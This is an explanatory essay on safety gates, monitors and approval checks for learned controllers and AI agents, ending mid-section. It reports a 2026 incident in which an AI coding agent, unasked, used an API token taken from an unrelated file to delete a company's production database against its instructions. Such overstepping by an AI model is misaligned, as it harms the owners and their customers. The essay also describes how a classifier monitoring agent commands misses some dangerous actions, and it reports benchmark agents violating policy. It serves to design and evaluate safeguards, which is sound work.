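Long before 2023, engineers had standard designs for safely using a controller they could not fully verify. One is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It pairs the complex controller with a simple one that engineers have proved safe, and a monitor selects which one has control.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s², and its software makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. A car's stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its braking rate.

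1. The perception software estimates that the obstacle is 15 metres away.
2. The learned controller proposes accelerating at 2 m/s².
3. The monitor calculates the result of obeying for one cycle. The car would travel 1.01 metres and reach 10.2 m/s, from which it needs 10.2²/10 = 10.4 metres to stop. The total is about 11.4 metres.
4. Since 15 is more than 11.4, the monitor lets the command through.

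If the estimate were 11 metres, the monitor would hand control to the simple controller, which would stop the car in 10 metres. The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still prevent a crash, so it tests where the car would be after the next command, not where it is now. The safety argument depends only on the monitor and the simple controller, so nobody needs to prove anything about the learned controller.

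The aviation standard ASTM F3269 applies this approach, known as run-time assurance, to aircraft with functions too complex to certify in the usual way. On a survey drone, for instance, a learned model might choose the route. A monitor would use the drone's position and speed to check whether it could soon leave its permitted area. If so, a switch would pass control to a recovery function that turns the drone back or lands it. Developers must build the monitor, switch and recovery function to a high standard, but not the route planner. The standard's architecture also has an input manager, which checks data before the monitor uses it.

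### Shields: replacing one action

A shield changes a learned controller's actions only when they would break a formal rule. Designers usually write the rule in temporal logic, which can describe sequences of events as well as single moments. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a rule that forbids a controller from choosing a certain action in three consecutive states.

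Suppose a learned controller operates the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank. The tank must never overflow, and once the valve moves, it must stay in its new position for three seconds. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second.

1. The sensor reads 95 litres, and the valve is closed.
2. The controller proposes opening it.
3. The shield checks a table of safe actions, which a program has calculated in advance. Opening the valve would commit it to three seconds of flow, or up to 6 litres, and the tank could reach 101. The table does not allow this.
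4. The shield sends "stay closed" to the valve instead.

It would have let the valve open at 94 litres. A check that looked only one second ahead would have allowed the valve to open at 95, because doing so would break no rule during the first second.

Alshiekh and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, worked out how to generate shields automatically from such rules. Their shields do not depend on the inner workings of the learned controller. In their tests, shielded controllers performed at least as well as unshielded ones. The main drawback they identify is that somebody must first supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations.

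### Where the guarantee ends

Both designs guarantee safety only for the state the software perceives. In the Simplex example, suppose the obstacle is 11 metres away but the perception software puts it at 15. The monitor makes the same calculation and lets the car accelerate. One cycle later, the obstacle is 9.99 metres away and the car needs 10.4 metres to stop. Even if perception is perfect from then on and the simple controller brakes at full strength, the car hits the obstacle at about 2 m/s.

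The proof is still valid because it assumes the distance is correct. Like the Washington Metro's speed limits, Cruise's rule failed because its input was false, although its logic was sound. Verifying the rule more thoroughly could not have prevented the dragging.

### Shields that allow for errors in perception

Recent designs try to make the shield account for perception errors. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) has the perception model return a set of possible states instead of a single best guess. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, tests the model on labelled examples and makes the sets large enough to include the true state at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

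Suppose an aircraft is taxiing along a centre line. If its possible positions are "on the line" and "slightly left", going straight may be safe in both, so the shield allows it. If they are "far left" and "far right", each possible turn is dangerous in one of them, so there may be no action the shield can allow, and the aircraft is then stuck.

Scarbro and colleagues tested this on a simulated small wheeled robot instead of an aircraft. They collected 5,500 camera images and divided the robot's position and heading into 15 states. From the model's measured errors, they calculated the probability that the robot would fail, get stuck or keep going for up to 30 steps. The new shield generally made failure less likely than one that relied on the single best guess. At the 95% setting, the robot rarely got stuck and in some cases completed more runs than with the ordinary shield. At 99% and 99.5%,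 the sets grew so large that the robot was very likely to get stuck and completed fewer runs.

The 95% rate applies to each image, not to a whole run. If errors were independent, the sets would include the true state at all 30 steps in only 21% of runs, compared with 86% at the 99.5% setting. A missed state does not always lead to a dangerous action, but the difference explains why a designer might choose the 99.5% setting even though the robot gets stuck more often. The rate also holds only if the robot meets the same mix of situations as in the calibration images. Scarbro and colleagues took those images with the robot placed at random, but a robot controlled by a shield visits some positions much more than others. They left this problem for future work.

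*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) measures the perception model's error rate separately for each true state, so the rates do not depend on how often the robot visits each state. It gives each rate as a range because a limited number of images can't establish the exact value. For example, a model that makes no mistakes on 100 images of one state could still have a true error rate of up to 3.6%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 images, the upper limit is about 0.4%.

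The shield keeps a range of probabilities for each state and updates it after every observation. Scarbro and Mangal give a worked example with two states, which could stand for "on the line" and "near the edge". Before the next image, the probability p of being on the line is between 0.4 and 0.6. The model then reports "on the line". It gives this answer 70–90% of the time when the aircraft is on the line (w₁) and 20–40% of the time when it is near the edge (w₂). Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

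p′ = p·w₁ / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₂)

The lowest possible value is 0.28/0.52, or about 0.54, when p = 0.4, w₁ = 0.7 and w₂ = 0.4. The highest is about 0.87. If an action is safe only on the line and the shield requires a probability of at least 0.6, it blocks the action because the lowest value is below 0.6. A shield that used the middle of each range would have calculated 0.73 and allowed the action.

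In tests on four simulated tasks, including taxiing, this method and its variants improved safety over earlier shields. But the version with a formal guarantee has to solve a series of optimisation problems after every observation, and it was too slow for the largest models. A faster version that samples possible states worked on larger models but lacks the guarantee. The guarantee no longer holds if conditions change the error rates, for example if fog makes the model less accurate than it was on the test images.

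Collisions with people would be hard for either method because there are so few examples. Cruise said this was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles driven by its cars. With a single real example, correctly classified, the range for the error rate would run from 0 to 97.5%. A shield that used this range would hardly ever let a car move after hitting somebody, which would have been the right decision in San Francisco. Simulated collisions could narrow the range, but only to the extent that they resemble real ones. Designers also have to include "person under the car" among the possible states, because a shield cannot assign a probability to a state that is missing from its model.

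### Sensors, thresholds and operating areas

The most obvious remedy is to add sensors. Cruise's car already had several cameras and lidars, but its own body blocked the lidars' view at the crucial moment, and the software did not use the camera that showed the pedestrian's legs. A sensor pointed at the ground beneath the car would have tested the precondition much more directly. As with paired train detectors, a detection by either sensor would have to block the manoeuvre, so harmless objects such as plastic bags would sometimes prevent a car from pulling over.

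Designers can also prevent the car from moving when its perception is uncertain. A threshold on the model's confidence score is easy to add, but learned models can assign high confidence to wrong outputs, especially in situations unlike their training examples. Cruise's tracking records contained a better warning sign. The software had followed the pedestrian for more than half a minute, then tracked her only intermittently in the last two seconds and lost her within a few feet of the car. A rule could forbid movement whenever a nearby person disappears from the tracking data without walking away. The Washington Metro's data showed a similar disappearance when a train entered a track circuit and never appeared in the next one.

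Restricted operating areas avoid some perception problems. An operator can limit its cars to certain streets, speeds, hours and weather, and a gate can enforce most of these limits using a map and a clock. Within a smaller area, test images are more likely to resemble what the cars will encounter, and lower speeds reduce the harm from mistakes. But restricting where a car drives gives little protection against a rare event that another driver can cause on any street. The collision happened within Cruise's permitted area, at an ordinary junction, with the car below the 25 mph limit.

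An operator can instead restrict what the car does after a collision. Koopman argues that Cruise's car should have needed approval from its remote staff before moving again. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had set off 0.05 seconds after stopping and was already pulling over. One of them reported seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet, so a short wait would probably have been enough for them to intervene. However, requiring approval would leave cars standing in traffic until somebody responded, which is also hazardous. San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for cars that blocked streets and emergency crews.

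## A coding agent that deleted a production database

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted a company's live database with a single command. It sent the command by a route on which the cloud host checked only that the request carried a valid password-like token. A cloud host's own records show who owns each volume (a virtual disk) it rents out and what is using it, so it doesn't have to guess, as Cruise's software did when it had to estimate where an injured woman was lying.

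The deleted database belonged to PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud host. The agent worked inside Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gave the company's reply in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

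### The call, step by step

The deletion happened on the afternoon of Friday 24 April.

1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login credentials didn't match.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a Railway volume. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It needed an API token, a long string of characters that a program sends to prove it may give commands. It found one in a file unrelated to its task.
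4. It sent the token to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the host commands. The request named one operation, `volumeDelete`, and one volume, whose identifier began 3d2c42fb.
5. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume at once. It held the production database, the one PocketOS's customers were using. The volume's backups disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane. He alerted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI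 agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent made the call, because a language model composes such an explanation afterwards and can produce a plausible one whatever happened. The rule the agent quoted is more informative. It prohibited destructive "git commands", which act on stored versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover this case, although its purpose clearly did. The rule was also only text in the agent's instructions, so it could not block the command once the agent issued it.

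### Where the founder and the host disagree

| | Crane's account | Abdelwahab's account |
|---|---|---|
| Token | PocketOS created it to add and remove web domains, but every Railway token had full powers | It had account-wide access, the broadest level, and narrower levels existed |
| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they went with it | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster backups off site |
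| Prevention | Railway should have limited tokens and required confirmation, and Cursor's guardrails should have worked | The API should have had an undo, and the agent bypassed existing protections by using an old route |

Each is partly right about the token. Railway's tokens could cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token could be limited to a single environment such as staging, so Crane was wrong that customers could not limit tokens by environment. But these levels restrict where a token works, not which operations it can run. A token for managing the live site's domains would presumably need access to the production environment, and could then delete volumes there. A fourth option, meant for outside apps, does have detailed permissions. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which level to choose, and that the easiest path gave a token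 more access than the work required.

Crane pointed to Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. According to Abdelwahab, the API call also marked the backups as deleted, so they vanished from the customer's screen. He does not specify which copy Railway used for the recovery. The data survived, but Crane did not know that over the weekend, when he had to decide whether to rebuild the bookings by hand.

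All three companies had a chance to prevent the loss. PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could read it, though Crane says he would never have stored it there if he had known what it could do. Cursor advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy production systems. Railway had built a separate connection for AI tools, with a fixed list of operations and short-lived tokens, and Abdelwahab wants agents to use that instead of the raw API. But a coding agent that can run any command on a developer's computer can also contact the API directly, as this one did. Railway was best placed to prevent the loss because every deletion has to pass through its systems, whatever program requests it.

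### A 48-hour delay on one route only

Railway already had a safeguard that would have saved the database. If a customer deleted a volume through the dashboard, the website where people manage their services, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it and emailed the customer a link to restore it. The API had no such delay. In outline:

```
delete a volume from the dashboard:  user confirms    -> ERASE after 48 hours
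delete a volume through the API:     token is valid   -> ERASE now
```

This is a failure of complete mediation, because the API bypassed the delay. The web page, where a person clicks a button, had stronger protection than the API, which programs often use with nobody watching. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had always relied on the API to carry out authenticated commands immediately.

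Railway's staff knew before the PocketOS incident that deletion worked differently in the API and the dashboard. On 13 April, a customer's database would not start because two volumes were attached to it. In *Postgress volume lost*, the customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported deleting the wrong one through the API. A Railway employee replied that the API deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. *Volume deleted via bad Terraform apply*, by another customer, davidmreed, describes an earlier loss, when Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services from a written description, deleted and recreated a service. Railway said it could not recover that volume either.

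Neither customer mentioned an AI agent, so the missing delay was already a danger when people or ordinary scripts deleted volumes. It is unclear why Railway could recover PocketOS's data but not theirs. The off-site copies may not have included their volumes, or the support staff may not have known to check those copies.

### Undo compared with refusal

Within days of the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. *Changelog #0288* explained that one command "shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database". Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make each token's access clearer.

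The new delay doesn't block anything. Railway's records can't establish whether a customer wants a volume deleted, so a gate can't use that to decide which deletions to refuse. It could instead check a proxy, such as whether a running service is using the volume. That check would probably have blocked the PocketOS call, but it would also block a customer who is deliberately shutting down an old service. On 13 April it would not have helped the customer choose between the two volumes, because both were attached to the same database.

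A delay doesn't rely on a proxy for whether a deletion is a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers delete 10,000 volumes a month and 10 of these deletions are mistakes. A gate that refuses to delete volumes in use might stop eight of the mistakes but also block 500 deletions that customers intended. A 48-hour delay blocks none of the 10,000 and allows every mistake that someone notices in that time to be reversed.

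A delay only helps if somebody notices the deletion in time. Crane noticed within minutes, but a firm that opens an archive once a month might not miss it until long after the deadline. A mistake made on Friday evening becomes permanent on Sunday evening. Railway's email helps because it reaches a person even if a program requested the deletion. The delay also has to cover every way of permanently erasing the data. If the same token could empty the list of recently deleted volumes, an agent trying to free up space could still destroy the data.

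Delay also suits only actions that can wait or be reversed. A mail program can delay sending a message for a minute, but nobody can take back a password once a stranger has copied it. Some deletions should not wait, such as when a customer must erase personal data promptly.

Several other measures might have changed what happened on 24 April.

| Measure | Effect on the PocketOS call | Remaining weakness |
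|---|---|---|
| Rule in the agent's instructions | Did not stop it | The agent may not follow it |
| Token limited to staging | Blocks it, unless staging and production shared the volume | Work on the live site needs a broader token |
| Token limited to managing domains | Blocks it | The agent may find another token |
| Typing the volume's name to confirm | Probably none | A program can send the name too |
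| Approval from the owner's phone | Holds it until the owner answers | The owner may approve without checking |
| 48-hour delay | Allows it, but the owner can undo it | Somebody must notice in time |

Crane asked for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggested typing the volume's name, but an agent using an API can supply the name itself. Approval by text message or email could meet his requirement, as long as the agent can't read the owner's messages.

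### When the precondition is a person's approval

An approval prompt is a gate with an unusual precondition, which is that a responsible person has considered the action and wants it to happen. The gate uses a click on "yes" as a proxy for this.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Most commands a coding agent proposes are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who rejected only the dangerous ones would still accept 99.9% of commands.

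To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This decline is approval fatigue, and traders at Citigroup had dismissed warnings similarly. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers protecting their own systems might do better.

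According to Anthropic, 62% of users had also avoided prompts, either by using a mode that skips them altogether or by telling Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips prompts. But users did pay attention to some requests, rejecting 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands.

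### A classifier in place of the prompt

In 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second language model approves or blocks commands in place of the user. In August it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. On 22 October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week.

1. Fixed rules allow tools that only read or search, along with specific commands that the user has approved in advance. Auto mode ignores very broad approvals, such as "any Python command", because nearly anything could then get past the classifier.
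2. The agent may edit files within the current project, where the user can review the changes afterwards.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and requests to outside services. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If that answer is "block", it considers the case again with written reasoning before it decides.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous. If it blocks three commands in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

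Anthropic published these error rates for the early version:

| Test set | Error measured | Quick answer alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real commands from Anthropic staff | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | False permits | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | False permits | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks but lets through more of the dangerous commands. The 17% figure is the most relevant to PocketOS, but it comes from about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could easily be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

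Anthropic's list of behaviour the classifier should block includes an agent searching files for other tokens after a login error. This closely resembles what happened at PocketOS. However, the classifier is part of Claude Code's auto mode, and PocketOS was using Cursor.

By the standard of the earlier sections, the classifier is a judge rather than a deterministic gate. Even its "hard denies", which cover actions such as sending secrets outside the company, depend on a model recognising that a command belongs in the forbidden category. Ordinary code can check some commands much faster. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a deterministic check on whether the files, modules and tools that a coding agent refers to exist. The check typically took 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 17.7 seconds for a language-model judge, and 94% of the commands it flagged were invalid. But the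 volume at PocketOS existed and the command was valid, so a check of this kind would not have flagged it. Nor could it have established whether the user had authorised the deletion, because no file or module records that.

### For and against replacing the prompts

The best evidence for the change is that the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester study, or 89%. The testers approved 800 of those 937, and they refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. If Anthropic had required both approvals, it would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so adding a tired human to the classifier would have made almost no difference in that experiment. The classifier's performance also stayed the same however long a session lasted.

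Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and because another model graded the harm. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs overall.

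Anthropic designed the classifier, published the results, and benefits commercially if agents can work for hours without interruption. Outside firms ran some of the tests. One of them, Apollo Research, attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Willison (2026), a programmer who had predicted a disaster involving coding agents that year, still wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists planted instructions.

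Another objection is that the classifier often lacks the facts it needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow a risky action if the user's intent is ambiguous or the model doesn't know enough about the user's systems. Because the classifier doesn't receive the results of the agent's look-ups, it could not tell from an identifier such as 3d2c42fb whether a volume belongs to staging or production. A developer who knows the system might recognise the identifier or look it up before answering.

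The classifier is clearly an improvement for someone who already skips every prompt, but Anthropic says it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads each command carefully, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people can review well when the requests are few and worth reading. It therefore seems sensible to let a classifier handle routine commands and save human approval for the rare ones that can do permanent damage, such as deleting a live database.

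### Two approvals and what a record of them proves

The EU's AI Act will restrict when organisations can act on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Under paragraph 5 of *Article 14*, in the current text given by the European Commission, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover coding agents, and national or EU law can waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where two checks would be disproportionate under that law.

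Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rule applies from 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

A second person helps only if they check for themselves. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous requests, as the testers did, and their errors were independent, together they would catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25%. If the second person trusted the first, the figure would stay at 13.6%. Comparing faces is a different task from reading commands, so these numbers only illustrate why the law requires separate checks. The Act's explanatory notes, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allow one of the two to be the system's operator, who may already believe the match is correct.

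A gate can enforce part of this rule by checking that two different accounts, both belonging to authorised staff, approved the same match before anyone acted, but it can't check that either person looked at the faces.

The same is true of any recorded approval. A reliable log proves that someone using a particular account approved a particular request at a particular time, but not that the account's owner was at the keyboard, or that the person read the request and understood what it would do. A digital signature can tie the approval more firmly to one key and one exact command, which also helps against manipulated agents, but the key holder may still not have read the command.

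An approval is more meaningful when the person giving it can see what the action will do. Someone asked to approve deleting volume 3d2c42fb may have to guess what it holds. The prompt could state that the volume holds the production database, that a customer-facing service is using it, and that deleting it will remove its backups. The host should take these details from its own records because the agent may be wrong about them. The agent at PocketOS reported that it had mistaken its target for something in staging. The approval should apply only to that volume and expire after a few minutes, so that the agent can't reuse it for another deletion or after the facts have changed.

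## Customer-service agents: what gates change in tests

A developer can test whether a gate helps by running the same tasks with and without it. This is difficult with coding agents, because nobody can list in advance everything a user might want deleted. A customer-service desk is easier to test because it has a written policy and a single database, and most requests have one right outcome. Many of the published experiments use τ²-bench or similar benchmarks. τ²-bench is the simulated airline desk whose tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids.

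In each of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks, a second language model plays the customer. At the end, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. If the customer had no right to cancel, the reservation should still be there.

### Four gates at the airline desk

Reddy and colleagues first studied how gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, failed without gates. In 78% of the failures, the database was wrong at the end even though no tool had returned an error. They then added four gates.

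- The cancellation gate blocks cancellations that the policy doesn't allow.
- The baggage gate blocks changes that charge the wrong amount for bags or remove bags against the rules.
- The passenger gate blocks any change to the number of passengers, which the policy never permits.
- The read-first gate blocks changes to a record that the agent hasn't looked up during the conversation.

| Agent | Runs in each condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
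|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated with new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gates raised success because a forbidden change usually makes the task impossible to complete correctly. If a gate blocks the change, the agent can still explain the refusal or offer something the policy allows. About 10 points of the 12.4-point gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. On those tasks, gpt-4o-mini's success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. Success on the other 24 tasks rose by 5 points, which could be chance.

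The agent was also more consistent with gates, completing 26% of tasks in all five runs, compared with 8% without them. This matters because an airline can't rerun a conversation until it turns out well. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while those without gates did so in at most one of 16. But gates can't correct an agent's confusion about what to do next. In another task, gpt-4o-mini kept getting the same refusal and failed all five times.

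The result for gpt-5.2 is weaker evidence because nobody has repeated it and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. In three tasks, the agent did worse after a gate blocked it. Neither model is current, and newer ones break fewer rules, so the same gates would probably help less today.

Reddy and colleagues also used the same 50 tasks to write and test their gates. Each gate explained its refusal, so part of the gain may come from the explanation rather than the block. They did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would have worked just as well. The gates failed open in all these tests.

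### How often each gate was right

Reddy and colleagues audited the gates by comparing each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a block as correct if the reference solution did not include that call. A gate's precision is the share of its blocks that were correct.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read-first | 90 | 70 | 78% |
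| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Basic economy (tested but left out of the final four) | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Passenger | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The overall gain had hidden the baggage gate's errors. With all five gates running, removing the cancellation gate lowered success, while removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points. Differences this small could be noise. The passenger gate, for instance, blocked only nine calls, all correctly, yet success rose without it.

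All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but even if each were an independent test, the true error rate could still be up to about 1.8%, at 95% confidence. Many of the blocks came from repeated runs of the same tasks, so the evidence is weaker than the count suggests. The audit also depends on the reference solutions, and an earlier release of the benchmark contained labelling errors.

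A developer can run this audit on a live system by having staff review a sample of blocked calls and check a sample of allowed calls for false permits.

### Where gates added little

Two further tests show when a gate isn't worth adding. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools already enforce many of the shop's rules. For example, the cancellation tool returns an error unless the order is still pending. On eight tasks, the success rate was 62.5% without added gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a bug in their gate, which blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

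A gate that checks whether a requested tool exists blocked nothing in 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of tool use. The success rate was 52.5% without the gate and 51.0% with it. The agents mostly failed by calling tools in the wrong order, which this gate couldn't detect.

The gain also depends on which tasks are tested. It was 30 points instead of 12.4 on eight airline tasks chosen because they push agents toward breaking the policy. A company should therefore first measure how often its own agent makes forbidden changes.

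### A gate on the tool or on the stage of the conversation

Programmers can also try to enforce a rule by dividing the conversation into stages and giving the agent different tools in each. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with a gate on the tools themselves, using τ-Knowledge, a set of 97 banking tasks in which the agent must verify the customer's identity before it changes anything.

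The staged agent moved from greeting the customer to verification, planning, carrying out the request and confirming the result. Ordinary code chose the stage and sent the agent back to verification if it reached the action stage too early. The other design let the agent use any tool in any order, but blocked every change until verification had succeeded.

| Design | Tasks with a change before verification | Tasks completed | Cost of the agent per task |
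|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| Stages | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Gate on the tools | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

With the gate on the tools, none of the 467 changes came before verification. The staged design failed because its code had to infer the stage from the conversation. When the code inferred the wrong stage, the agent could make a change without passing the check. Restricting the tools at each stage also left the agent without some it needed, which probably explains much of the drop in success.

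The comparison used one model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, with one run of each task. Without a gate, it broke the rule in only about four tasks, so the gate had little to prevent. Lim and colleagues did not try the gate on Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, which would have been a harder test because it made a change too early in 41.7% of tasks. Written instructions on how to handle each request cut Haiku's early changes to 15.6% of tasks, but the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%.

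They also found that these rates depend on the simulated customer. Qwen3.5-Flash, a model from Alibaba, broke the verification rule in 32.0% of tasks with one simulated customer and in 10.4% with another. A weaker simulator often failed to take the agent through the identity check, so the agent reached the point of making changes without it. Violation rates from studies with different simulated customers are therefore not comparable.

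An agent can also have a low violation rate because it never acts. In one task, a small model called Gemma-4 only looked up the same customer 27 times, so it broke no rules but didn't help the customer.

### How much of a policy fixed checks can enforce

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined how much of a typical policy is state-decidable. They reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security and found only seven with rules precise enough to verify. Another 49 gave the agent no safety rules, and 19 set only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe".

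They then went through three policies requirement by requirement. Two were τ²-bench's airline policy and the policy from CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant in a car. The third was for MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records but had no such policy, so they used language models to write one.

| Policy | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by fixed checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
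| τ²-bench airline | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Most of the 93 requirements need only simple code. For the airline, checking the tool call against the records is enough for 81% of the enforceable requirements. Other simple measures include having the program, rather than the agent, ask the customer for confirmation. Only five requirements, all medical, need the gate to track the order of events or where information has travelled.

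The airline share is much higher than the share *PolicyGuard* found checkable from a call's arguments alone, mainly because Hong and colleagues also let their gates read records and request further information. For example, they added the customer's ID to the cancellation tool's arguments so that the gate could compare it with the ticket owner's. But the agent supplies that ID, so unless something else verifies it, an agent that copies the owner's ID from the ticket will pass the check.

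The 74% figure depends on the mix of policies, and rises to 86% without the medical policy, which did not come from a hospital. It also covers only rules that were already stated precisely, and most benchmarks don't state their rules that way. Even after classing a requirement as enforceable, a programmer has to know the right values to check. Hong and colleagues left out ten of the medical checks because they lacked the expertise, for example on the proper dosage units for each drug.

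The requirements that fixed checks couldn't enforce fell into four groups:

- **Manner.** A medical assistant must stay neutral in tone.
- **Accuracy.** The agent must not give information that came from neither the customer nor the tools.
- **Procedure.** An airline agent must ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip.
- **Common sense.** The agent must decide, for example, whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for something.

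A programmer could enforce the procedure by giving each stage to a separate agent. This would require redesigning the system, and the staged banking agent shows that doing so can have serious drawbacks.

### Violations and success with the checks in place

In their third study, Hong and colleagues built the checks and measured their effect. The agents had the full policy in their instructions throughout. The violation rates below cover only rules the checks could enforce.

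| Test | Agent | Runs with a violation, no checks | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench, manipulative users | GPT-5 | 62% | – | – |

With the checks on, the violation rate was zero in every test. But the same code defines violations and blocks them, so the rate would be zero even if a programmer had written a rule wrongly. CAR-bench provides a partly independent measure, in which a language model helps judge whether the agent followed the policy. That score rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

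The gains in success on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench are too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the airline gains could be. The results count against the common worry that checks stop agents from getting their work done. They also show that a better model commits fewer violations but still commits some. GPT-5 broke a checkable airline rule in at least one run in five, and Hong and colleagues could not classify another 10% of its runs.

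The design of the tools also affected how often the agent broke rules. MedAgentBench originally let the agent write its own web requests to the records system, and GPT-5 broke a rule in 39% of runs. Replacing those requests with eight specific tools reduced the figure to 23% before anyone added a check.

### Rewriting the "compensation" rule

Programmers can make some vague rules enforceable by rewriting them. The airline policy says, "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it". Code can't reliably decide what counts as an explicit request. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". As a gate, the new rule is:

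```
gate(issue compensation):
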